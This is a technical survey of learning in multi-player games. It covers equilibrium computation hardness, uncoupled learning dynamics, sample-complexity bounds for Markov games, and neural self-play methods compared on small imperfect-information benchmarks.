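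Weakening the penalty during training is harder in sampled games. *NashPG* (2025) reports tests with PPO, the most common policy-gradient method, in which the penalty strength fell from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001 during training. In every case, exploitability rose as the penalty weakened. The paper attributes this to the same trade-off as in the game xy, where the step size has to stay small relative to the penalty, and suggests that careful tuning might reduce the problem. Regularised self-play has still produced superhuman play in Stratego, without a theorem that covers annealing, sampled games or neural networks.

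## Proofs for three or more players

The proofs for two-player zero-sum games depend on the players having exactly opposed interests. With a third player, or with two players who share some interests, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff when others change their policies, and low regret no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every such game, and there are good reasons to think none exists. Learning can still reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium in a few special classes of games.

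### Equilibria that do not mix

In this game, two players earn something only if they choose the same side.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays left** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row and Column are rewarded only if both play left or both play right. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0. But if Row plays left and Column plays right, each following a policy from a different equilibrium, both get 0. The same mismatch causes the crash in the game of Chicken. It doesn't occur in two-player zero-sum games, but here each player has to know which equilibrium the other is following.

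Learners can also settle on the worse equilibrium. Left is the better reply only to an opponent who plays left more than a third of the time. Two learners who both start below that level and shift toward the action with the higher reward will end up playing right, where each earns 1 instead of 2 and would earn less by switching alone. Albrecht and colleagues treat this problem, equilibrium selection, as a separate challenge.

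With three players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a player its equilibrium average, even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. One equilibrium is for all three to pick independently at random with equal odds, which averages 0 for each. Another is for all three to always pick heads. If one player follows the first equilibrium while the other two follow the second, that player differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average. Six-player poker is also zero-sum, but a program that wins at it lacks the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy has in a two-player zero-sum game.

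Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that any game becomes zero-sum if it gains a player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of everyone else's rewards, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) recall in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player games of any kind.

### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

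John Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem implies that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, but it gives no quick way to find that point. In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description.

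In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. NP-completeness, the usual mark of a hard problem, doesn't fit here because it depends on the possibility that no solution exists. PPAD's defining problem uses a network of one-way arrows in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. An end must exist because a path in a finite network has to stop somewhere. But a short program can describe a network with 2ⁿ points, and following the arrows may then take exponentially many steps.

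PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this search. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three players. They represent a point in a cube using three players with two actions each, where each player's probability of choosing one of the actions gives one coordinate. Additional players act as arithmetic and logic gates, with rewards that make their best responses compute a given function of the point. The three coordinate players are in equilibrium only where the function maps the point to itself, so every equilibrium encodes a fixed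 point. The proof then reduces this network of players to a three-player game. Within months, Chen and Deng proved that the two-player case is also PPAD-complete, although researchers had conjectured that it was easy.

How much it helps to accept an approximate equilibrium depends on the allowed error. For games with n actions per player, Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is still PPAD-complete if the error is n⁻ᶜ, for any fixed c above 0. If the error ε stays fixed as the game grows, an older algorithm takes time n^(O(log n/ε²)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

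These hardness results are conditional, because PPAD problems would be easy if P equalled NP. Researchers believe the problems are hard because decades of attempts to solve them efficiently have failed, and because certain natural types of algorithm provably need exponential time. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou drew a conclusion for economics: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that several kinds of computationally tractable learning process cannot reach a Nash equilibrium in every game unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. This challenges a common defence of the Nash equilibrium, that real players eventually reach one by learning.

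### Learners that don't know each other's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's next move can depend on everyone's current policies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. This holds however much computing power the players have.

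One of their examples has three players in a circle with two actions each. Each player earns 1 for differing from the next player and 0 for matching. They can't all differ from their neighbours, so no deterministic equilibrium exists, and in the only equilibrium everyone plays each action half the time. The proof compares this game with close relatives:

1. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Raise player 3's reward for one of the two ways of differing from 1 to 1.1. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays one action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, and the other two stay at one half.
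2. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest at 0.524 while the others play one half.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest there in the original game.
4. The same goes for any small change in the reward. In the original game, then, nothing pulls player 1 back to one half after a small displacement, and by symmetry the same is true of players 2 and 3.

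Near the equilibrium, the growth rates of small disturbances add up to the sum of the players' reactions to their own displacements. That sum is zero, so the rates can't all be negative, as stable convergence requires. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) extends the argument to quantum games and explains that a player can't tell its own game from nearby games with different equilibria. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

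The theorem covers deterministic rules that respond only to current policies, and other kinds of rule can do better. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players can find a Nash equilibrium if they experiment at random and have some memory. Two rounds of memory are enough when a deterministic equilibrium exists. These procedures are closer to searching than to gradual improvement, so they are unpromising for large games. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes rules that use predictions of where play is heading and reach the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

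*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) states that, for several standard families of rules, the equilibria that attract all nearby play are exactly the strict ones, in which each player has a single best action. The two matching outcomes in the coordination game are strict, but an equilibrium that requires randomising never is.

A self-play program usually runs all the players and has access to all their payoffs, so it doesn't need an uncoupled rule, but learners with separate owners often do.

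### What low regret still guarantees

Uncoupled learners can reach correlated equilibria, in which players' actions can depend on a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must exist either in the equilibrium or in the learning.

In a one-step game with any number of players, nobody can gain more than ε per round by committing in advance to one action against the others' recorded play if every player's regret per round is below ε. The distribution of recorded joint actions is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Players can achieve this low regret with regret matching.

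The record has to keep the players' actions from each round together. Suppose the players of the coordination game both went left in half the rounds and both went right in the other half. Each averaged 1.5, while always playing left would have averaged 1, so neither has any regret. If each player now follows only its own average policy, left half the time and right half the time, they earn 0.75 each. A player who switched to always playing left would earn 1, so the two average policies are not an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, separately averaged policies do form an equilibrium when neither player has regret, which is why counterfactual regret minimisation can use an average policy.

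Linear programming can also find a coarse correlated equilibrium, including the one with the highest total reward. But it needs a variable for each joint action, as Albrecht and colleagues note, and ten players with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. Regret matching needs only 50 running totals for the same game, but it gives no control over which equilibrium it finds.

In a correlated equilibrium in the strict sense, players must also have no reason to deviate after seeing their own signals. The traffic light in Chicken meets this condition. A driver told to swerve knows that the other driver is equally likely to stay on course or swerve, and averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by staying on course. A driver told to stay on course gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. Ordinary low regret guarantees only the coarse version. Garrido-Merchán (2026) remarks in *When Is a Game a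 Markov Decision Process?* that people often credit no-regret self-play with reaching the strict one.

### Policies with and without a clock

In a Markov game, it matters whether a policy may depend on time. A stationary policy gives the same action probabilities whenever the game returns to a state, while a time-dependent policy can vary them with the number of steps played so far.

If the rules are known, time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute by working backwards. The algorithm solves a one-step game in each state at the last step, adds the resulting values to the rewards of the step before, and repeats this back to the first step. If the game never ends but future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the algorithm can cut the game off after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps with an error of about ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 steps.

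A stationary policy can't be computed backward from a last step, because there isn't one. Its action probabilities in one state depend on the values of other states, and those values depend on the policy. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds even for two players who take turns, with γ = ½ and a fixed error tolerance. In a turn-based game only one player acts at a time, so there is nothing to correlate and the coarse correlated equilibria are effectively Nash equilibria. This version of the result applies when the policy must be near equilibrium from every state. If it only has to be near equilibrium on average over starting states, the proof for a fixed tolerance relies on an unproven conjecture.

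That left open whether the problem is hard only when the equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it is also hard when they do not. In the games they studied, one player controls every move between states, while both players affect the rewards. The problem remains PPAD-complete even with two actions per player. It becomes tractable if the players can draw one shared random number at the start and use it throughout, so the difficulty depends on fairly small details of what a policy may use.

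#### Independent learning

Running regret matching over complete policies is as impractical in Markov games as it is in poker. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm run independently by every agent can give each of them low regret. The result holds for two players whose policies ignore the history of play, and for three players with policies of any kind. If the rules are unknown, the number of policies to try out grows exponentially with the number of players, even without a complexity assumption.

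The results of Foster and colleagues hold even when one program controls all the agents, so they also apply to self-play. If training produced T sets of independent policies with low regret, a lottery over those sets would be a coarse correlated equilibrium. But in a long game, a player who deviates can watch the opponents, work out which set they are probably using, and respond to it. Foster and colleagues built Markov games in which the lottery can remain an equilibrium against such a player only if it reveals an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-step game whose equilibria are hard to approximate.

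Efficient algorithms exist if regret is measured only against deviations that ignore history. The V-learning algorithm lets agents train independently, then uses shared random numbers to assemble a coarse correlated equilibrium from their records, although the policies they played during training need not have low regret. Its output generally depends on more than the current state and step. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give another algorithm whose output depends only on the state and step, and it needs a polynomial number of games.

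### Where learning provably works

In a potential game, there is a single function Φ such that whenever one player switches actions alone, its gain equals the change in Φ. The coordination game is an example, with the common reward as Φ. If players switch one at a time and only when they gain, each switch raises Φ, so no combination of actions repeats. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the switching must end, and it ends at a Nash equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone.

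Markov potential games extend this idea to many steps. *Advancing Multi-Agent Systems with Scalable and Robust Learning and Control* (Runyu Zhang, 2025) uses the fact that in these games every point where the players' policy gradients vanish, subject to the constraints on probabilities, is a Nash equilibrium. Gradient methods can therefore find a Nash equilibrium from sampled play. That equilibrium may still be a bad one, such as both players choosing right in the coordination game, and Zhang develops separate methods for steering learners towards better equilibria.

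The condition on Φ is strict, so recent work allows a mismatch of up to α between a player's gain and the change in Φ. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, prove that in such games the error from learning on n stored plays can fall as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, down to a remainder that depends on α. Apart from that remainder, ten times as much data cuts the error tenfold, compared with about threefold at the usual rate.

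Their assumptions are narrow:

- The game lasts one step, though the players may first observe a context.
- A penalty keeps each policy near a known reference policy, and the error refers to the penalised game.
- The learner's family of reward models must include the true rewards.
- The stored data must cover anything one player might do while the others follow the reference policy.

The fact that every finite game is an α-potential game for some α does not in general provide a way past PPAD-hardness, although Chen and Zhang emphasise it and present it as one. In matching pennies with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, four switches in a row, each gaining 1 for the player who makes it, lead back to the starting point. Φ must then return to its old value, so α is at least 1. Under Chen and Zhang's bound, no player can gain more than 2α by switching away from policies that maximise Φ. Here 2α is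 at least 2, but no player can ever gain more than 1 in this game, so the bound rules nothing out.

Some other games with many players have guarantees. Farina and colleagues mention networks of two-player games in which all rewards add to zero. In these games, the players' marginal strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, as in a two-player zero-sum game. Hart and Mas-Colell add games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse than another action.

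### Worst cases and ordinary games

Hardness proofs concern only the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every game, and the games they use are encodings of circuits, not games people would play. The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games can take exponentially many steps but appears efficient in practice, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou acknowledge. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that random two-player games are easy to solve.

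The hard cases are more difficult to remove than this suggests. The simplex algorithm for linear programming also has exponential worst cases, but small random changes to the numbers make it fast on average. Many researchers hoped to find an algorithm for two-player equilibria with the same property, but Chen and colleagues proved that none exists unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm. Their result doesn't show that any particular game is hard, so the objection still seems largely right. Hardness explains why no general guarantee exists but gives little reason to expect self-play to fail in a given game.

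Another response is to settle for coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, but these can include behaviour that makes no sense. Suppose the coordination game gives Row a third action, "left with a fee", which counts as left but lowers Row's payoff by 0.1. A coin decides whether Row plays this action and the other player goes left, or both go right. Row averages 1.45, and committing in advance to plain left would bring only 1, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet it is a poor prediction of what Row would do, and poor advice, because Row would do better to play plain left whenever the coin calls for the fee. Particular learning rules may avoid such outcomes, but low regret alone doesn't exclude them.

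A coarse correlated equilibrium also needs something to coordinate the players, such as a shared random signal. Chen and Zhang argue that Nash equilibria remain important where such coordination is impractical. A program that trains with copies of itself and then plays with strangers, as in the negotiation game Diplomacy, has no such signal in common with them.

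## Proofs about sample size

The number of samples needed to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium depends mainly on whether the learner estimates the outcome of every joint action. If it does, it needs samples in proportion to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent runs its own low-regret learner instead, the number of samples depends on how many actions each agent has, not on the number of joint actions.

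### What the bounds count

Most results concern Markov games with S states and a fixed length of H steps, called the horizon, in which agent i has Aᵢ actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an agent's total lies between 0 and H. With high probability, the learner must output policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With H = 10, an ε of 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible total. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the number of samples needed grows but can't be used to predict the length of a training run.

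A sample here is one environment step. Some papers instead count episodes, which are complete plays of H steps, so their bounds look smaller by a factor of H.

Learners can get samples by querying a simulator or by playing. The simulator, which theorists call a generative model, takes any state, step and joint action and returns a random next state. A learner that plays must first reach the state. If a state at the tenth step lies behind nine correct choices between two actions, random play reaches it once in 512 episodes on average, while the simulator can start there. Algorithms that learn by playing therefore usually add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely visited states, so that the agents explore them.

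### The curse of multiagency

The most direct approach is to estimate the game and then solve the estimate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on sample complexity, describe it in two stages:

1. For every state, step and joint action, draw N next states from the simulator and record how often each one occurs.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the game with these estimated probabilities.

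The first stage covers S × H × (A₁ × … × Aₘ) combinations for m agents. As for N, an average of N samples that vary by up to H has an error of about H/√N, and over H steps such errors could add up to H²/√N. Keeping that below ε would take N of order H⁴/ε². A sharper argument needs only H³/ε², because the variances at the separate steps of a play add up to at most about H², not H³. The total is then

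samples ≈ H⁴ × S × (A₁ × … × Aₘ) / ε²

for any ε up to √H. The exponential growth of the product is the curse of multiagency. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. With S = 1,000, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor H⁴S/ε² is 10⁹, so ten agents need about 10¹⁶ samples. Even a single sample of each combination would take about 10¹¹.

### One learner per agent

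In a one-step game, agents that learn separately can avoid needing a number of rounds that grows with the product of their action counts. An agent that has A actions and sees only its own payoffs can keep its regret over T rounds to order √(AT), so its regret per round falls below ε after about A/ε² rounds. For ten agents with five actions each and ε = 0.1, 5/0.1² = 500 rounds are enough, again ignoring constants and logarithms, because all ten learn from the same rounds. The record of their joint play is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Filling in the payoff table would take at least 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rounds, one for each combination of actions.

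#### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended this idea to Markov games that the agents learn by playing. For every state and step, each agent keeps an estimated value V and a separate bandit algorithm, a learner that adjusts its policy using only the payoff of the action it took. When an agent meets state s at step h for the t-th time, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy there, receives a reward r and sees the next state s′.
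2. It moves its value estimate towards the new evidence: new V(s, h) = (1 − α) × V(s, h) + α × [r + V(s′, h+1) + bonus], with α = (H + 1)/(H + t). It caps the result at the largest total still obtainable.
3. It passes the loss [H − r − V(s′, h+1)]/H to the bandit algorithm for that state and step, which makes actions with high losses less likely.

The weight α favours recent visits because earlier ones relied on poorer estimates of the next step's value. With H = 10, the tenth visit gets a weight of 11/20, compared with 1/10 in an ordinary average.

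The other agents affect these updates only through r and s′. Their policies still change as they learn, but the bandit algorithm's regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one that other learners produce. The agent also avoids storing a value for every joint action, which a direct extension of Q-learning to several agents would require.

Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium within about H⁵ × S × max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, or H⁶ × S × max Aᵢ/ε² samples. The ten agents need about 5 × 10¹¹ samples. In two-player zero-sum games, the same number of episodes yields an approximate Nash equilibrium.

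The guarantee covers a policy assembled from the training record, not the last policy the agents used. To play it, the agents first draw a training episode at random. At each step, they draw one of their visits to the current state from before that episode, with probabilities set by the weights α, and play the policy they had at that visit. The episode of that visit then replaces the previously drawn episode for the next step. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, all agents must make the same draws, so they need a shared random seed.

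#### Q-FTRL

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, use the simulator to settle one step of the game at a time. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, begins at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards. At each step it runs K rounds. In every round it does the following for each agent, each state s and each of that agent's own actions a:

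1. It draws the other agents' actions from their current policies and queries the simulator once, which gives a reward and a next state s′.
2. It adds the reward to the value already computed for s′, and mixes the sum into a running average Q(s, a).
3. It sets the agent's next policy so that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(η × Q(s, a)), where η controls how strongly the policy favours better actions.

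The third line is a follow-the-regularised-leader rule, which gives the algorithm its name. After K rounds, the algorithm computes the value of each state from the averages, adds a bonus for uncertainty and moves back one step. The policy for the finished step is a weighted mixture of the policies from the K rounds.

Each round takes one sample per state and individual action, or S × (A₁ + … + Aₘ) samples, and the number of rounds, K, has to be of order H³/ε². The total over H steps is therefore of order H⁴ × S × (A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε². For the ten agents, this means 100,000 rounds of 50,000 samples at each of ten steps, or 5 × 10¹⁰ samples. Estimating the whole game takes about 200,000 times as many.

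The bound contains a sum because Q-FTRL draws separate samples for each agent. In V-learning, all the agents learn from every play, so only the largest action count matters. However, V-learning's bound grows faster with the horizon H. Jin and colleagues trace one of its extra factors of H to the heavy weighting of recent visits, and suggest that a finer regret bound could remove the other. The analysis of Q-FTRL uses such a bound, and the algorithm can weight its rounds more evenly because the next step's values are final before it uses them.

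### The lower bound and the remaining gap

A minimax lower bound gives the number of samples that even the best learner needs in the worst game of a given size. In their monograph, Chen and colleagues give a bound of order H⁴ × S × max Aᵢ/ε². For any learner with fewer samples, there is a zero-sum game in which it misses the target accuracy with probability at least 1/4. Markov games are at least as hard in the worst case as single-agent problems, because a game in which only one agent's actions have any effect is a single-agent problem.

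| Method | Access to the game | Samples | Ten agents with five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole game | Simulator | H⁴S × product of Aᵢ / ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| V-learning | Playing | H⁶S × max Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Q-FTRL | Simulator | H⁴S × sum of Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lower bound | Simulator | H⁴S × max Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10⁹ |

For two players, or any fixed number, Q-FTRL matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. With many agents, a gap remains because Q-FTRL's sample use grows with the sum of the action counts, while the lower bound grows with the largest count. In the example, the gap is a factor of ten. The monograph lists closing it as an open question. Chen and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can match the lower bound, since V-learning already depends only on the largest count.

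*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, November 2026) replaces the sum with a maximum but adds a factor of H. All agents learn from the same simulator queries, and the method needs H⁵ × S × max Aᵢ/ε² samples in ordinary games with known rewards. If all agents have the same number of actions, this improves on Q-FTRL when there are more agents than steps. In the example, with ten agents and ten steps, the two bounds are equal. For learning by playing, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) gives a bound of the same order as V-learning's, which is still a factor of H² above the lower bound.

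### What the saving costs

With three or more players, the saving generally applies only to equilibria weaker than Nash. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites a proof that learning an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in the number of agents, even in one-step games with two actions each. Faster computers would not remove this obstacle, which is separate from the difficulty of computing such an equilibrium. Correlated equilibria in the strict sense can be learned without this exponential growth, but V-learning's bound for them contains the square of the largest action count, which is 25 instead of 5 in the example.

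Potential games are an exception. Song and colleagues find approximate Nash equilibria in Markov potential games using a number of episodes that grows with the sum of the action counts. For the ten agents, their bound is at most about 5 × 10¹² episodes. The bound grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a 1/ε² bound.

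V-learning also needs a lot of memory. Jin and colleagues note that its training records grow only linearly with the number of agents, whereas a table of joint-action probabilities grows exponentially. With ten agents, however, the records are larger. Each of 5 × 10¹⁰ episodes changes the policies at ten steps, with 50 probabilities per step, so a full record holds 2.5 × 10¹³ numbers, while the table would hold about 10¹¹. The records are smaller than the table only with 14 or more agents.

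A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, so agents don't need the long record at execution. Q-FTRL produces such a policy, though for a coarse correlated equilibrium the agents still need a common random draw at each step. For learners that have to play the game to collect samples, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) quotes an earlier bound of H¹¹ × S³ × max Aᵢ/ε³ for a Markov policy. In the example, this is 5 × 10²³ samples, far more than the 10¹⁶ for estimating the whole game with a simulator. A bound without the product of the agents' action counts therefore isn't necessarily smaller at realistic numbers of agents. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) later improved the bound for Markov policies.

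Low regret during training, which V-learning doesn't guarantee, also takes many episodes. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, require it of agents that use only their own feedback and no shared randomness. With full feedback, their algorithm's error after T episodes scales as T^(−3/(3H+1)). For H = 10, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

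### Function approximation and robustness

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, S. Function approximation can replace S in the bound with d, the number of numerical features used to describe each situation. But if one central model uses features of the state and the joint action, d can be as large as S times the product of the agents' action counts. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* instead gives each agent its own model, and its bounds don't contain this product.

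In the linear version that Gai and Shi study, each agent's expected reward and next-state probabilities must be linear in known features of the state and its own action, whatever policies the other agents follow. This strong condition excludes the neural networks of large self-play programs, which learn their features during training. With a simulator, Gai and Shi's algorithm needs H⁹ × d³/ε⁴ samples, even if there are infinitely many states. With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and only 100 features (d = 100), that is 10¹⁹ samples.

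The algorithm needs some of these samples because it also produces robust policies, which must do well even if the real transition probabilities differ from the simulator's by up to a distance ρ. Each agent therefore values an action as if up to a share ρ of the probability could move to the worst state.

Robustness creates a problem for agents that learn separately. Wang illustrates it with two next states worth 0 and 1 and a ρ of ½, which allows half the probability to move to the worse state. Suppose the other agents' random choices lead to each state half the time. After the shift, a choice that leads to the good state for certain is worth ½ and one that leads to the bad state is worth 0, so the correct average is ¼. A learner that pools its samples sees an even mixture of the two states, and shifting half the probability in that mixture gives a value of 0. A single next state per round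 also gives a biased estimate, but V-learning and Q-FTRL rely on that estimate being unbiased.

Wang's algorithm therefore makes many queries of each joint action that comes up before it updates. It needs H⁵ × D⁴ × S × max Aᵢ/ε⁴ samples, where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. The bound for estimating the whole robust game is H³ × D × S × (product of Aᵢ)/ε². For the ten agents and ρ = 0.5, Wang's bound is 8 × 10¹³ and the bound for estimating the whole game is 2 × 10¹⁵. For ρ = 0.1, they are 5 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶, so estimating the whole game has the better guarantee.

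### Games as large as Stratego

Stratego has imperfect information, so the relevant measure is the number of information sets rather than the number of states. An information set groups all the situations that a player can't tell apart. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has X information sets and A actions, and the other has Y information sets and B actions. Both algorithms find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in about (XA + YB)/ε² episodes, and the paper proves a lower bound of the same form.

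Both algorithms explore by choosing each action in proportion to the number of later information sets it can lead to. If one action leads to nine information sets and another to only one, choosing evenly would give the single set half of all visits and each of the other nine an eighteenth. Balanced exploration gives each of the ten a tenth, counting only the effect of the player's own choices.

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces of 12 kinds on 40 squares, which allows about 1.4 × 10³³ different set-ups. A player knows its own set-up, so each one is a separate information set before anyone has moved. With ε = 0.1, these set-ups alone put the lower bound above 10³⁵ episodes. Playing them at a billion games a second would take over 10¹⁸ years, yet programs have reached superhuman play in Stratego with a tiny fraction of that many games.

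Table-based guarantees for Go are no more useful. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) names Go as a game that suits its algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. It describes Go as having 2³⁶¹ states, about 360 actions per player and at least 150 steps. With these figures, the paper's main sample bound applies only after more than 10¹³⁵ samples.

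The lower bound is consistent with the success in Stratego, because it applies to learners that must succeed in every game with that many information sets. In some of those games, the best move in each information set is unrelated to the best move in any other, so experience in one does not help in another. In Stratego, swapping two pieces in the back row will often leave the best opening move unchanged, and a neural network can apply what it learned from one set-up to the other. The number of information sets does not measure how similar they are, so it can't predict how many games such a network needs. The bound also concerns finding an approximate equilibrium, and a program can beat every human player without finding one.

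## Controlled comparisons of algorithms

Only experiments can show how much play a neural network needs in practice. For about a decade, most researchers who applied neural networks to imperfect-information games assumed that plain self-play would cycle, and they adapted fictitious play, double oracle or CFR instead. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption in 7,000 training runs on games small enough for exact measurement. Ordinary policy-gradient methods with an unusually strong penalty did at least as well as the adapted methods and usually better.

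### From tables to networks

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, uses two networks per player. One uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a response to the opponent's average policy. The other approximates the player's own average policy by imitating a large random sample of the first network's past moves. Robinson's convergence proof assumes an exact best response in every round, but NFSP's best response is only partly trained, against an average policy that keeps changing, and the imitation adds further error.

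Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from 2017, are the neural version of double oracle. PSRO trains each new policy in a separate reinforcement-learning run against the current equilibrium mixture. The program estimates the payoff between two policies by playing them against each other, for 1,000 games by default. In a win-or-lose game, this gives a standard error of about 0.03. Table-based double oracle stops when no policy improves on the mixture, but in PSRO a trained network may fail to improve on it only because its training run was too short.

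CFR needs the value of every action in a situation, including actions not taken. A program that learns from sampled games can correct for the missing actions by importance weighting, which divides each outcome by the probability of sampling it. If the sampler chooses evenly among three actions at each of eight turns, a given line of play comes up about once in 6,561 games, and its result is multiplied by 6,561. The resulting estimates are right on average, but the network has to learn from values that are nearly always zero and occasionally enormous.

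ESCHER, a CFR-based method from 2023, avoids dividing by sampling probabilities by training a network to estimate the value of each action. According to Rudolph and colleagues, it must then collect its data with uniformly random play, which seldom reaches the positions that matter in games between good players. It also needs another network to represent the average policy.

R-NaD's proof requires an exact solution of each altered game. The neural version instead trains for a preset time and uses whatever network results as the next reference.

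PPO was not designed for games with hidden information at all. The case for it rests on its resemblance to magnetic mirror descent (MMD), whose update picks the policy that maximises

expected reward − τ × distance from the magnet − (1/η) × distance from the current policy

PPO has a counterpart to each term in MMD's objective. It raises the expected reward, and its entropy bonus pulls the policy towards the uniform one. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 10%, in one round of updates. Rudolph and colleagues reasoned that if MMD works in these games, PPO should too, given the right settings.

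*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves convergence for a regularised policy gradient with alternating updates. Extending that result to PPO with neural networks is an argument by analogy, because, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* notes, no general theorem covers that case.

### Five games with exact scores

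Most earlier papers on these methods measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Over ten million steps, a program visits each of them about 10,000 times on average, so the test measures precision in a few familiar situations. In large games, a program mostly meets situations it has never seen. Many papers therefore added matches between programs in larger games, but no two groups used the same opponents. Match results can also be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This makes it hard to rank programs or tune their settings, since settings that do well against one opponent may do badly against the next.

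Exact exploitability avoids both problems because it always measures performance against the best possible opponent, but it was hard to compute. When Rudolph and colleagues tried OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such experiments, on their five games, it ran out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. They wrote a program that finds a best response in 11 to 47 seconds, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree.

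Four of the five games are versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, each played under classical and "abrupt" rules. In both games, players cannot see each other's pieces. In Dark Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other tries to connect the left and right. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose again under the classical rules and loses the turn under the abrupt rules. The fifth game is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one calls the other a liar.

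These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets. In abrupt Dark Hex, the largest, ten million steps average less than half a visit per information set, so a network has to generalise.

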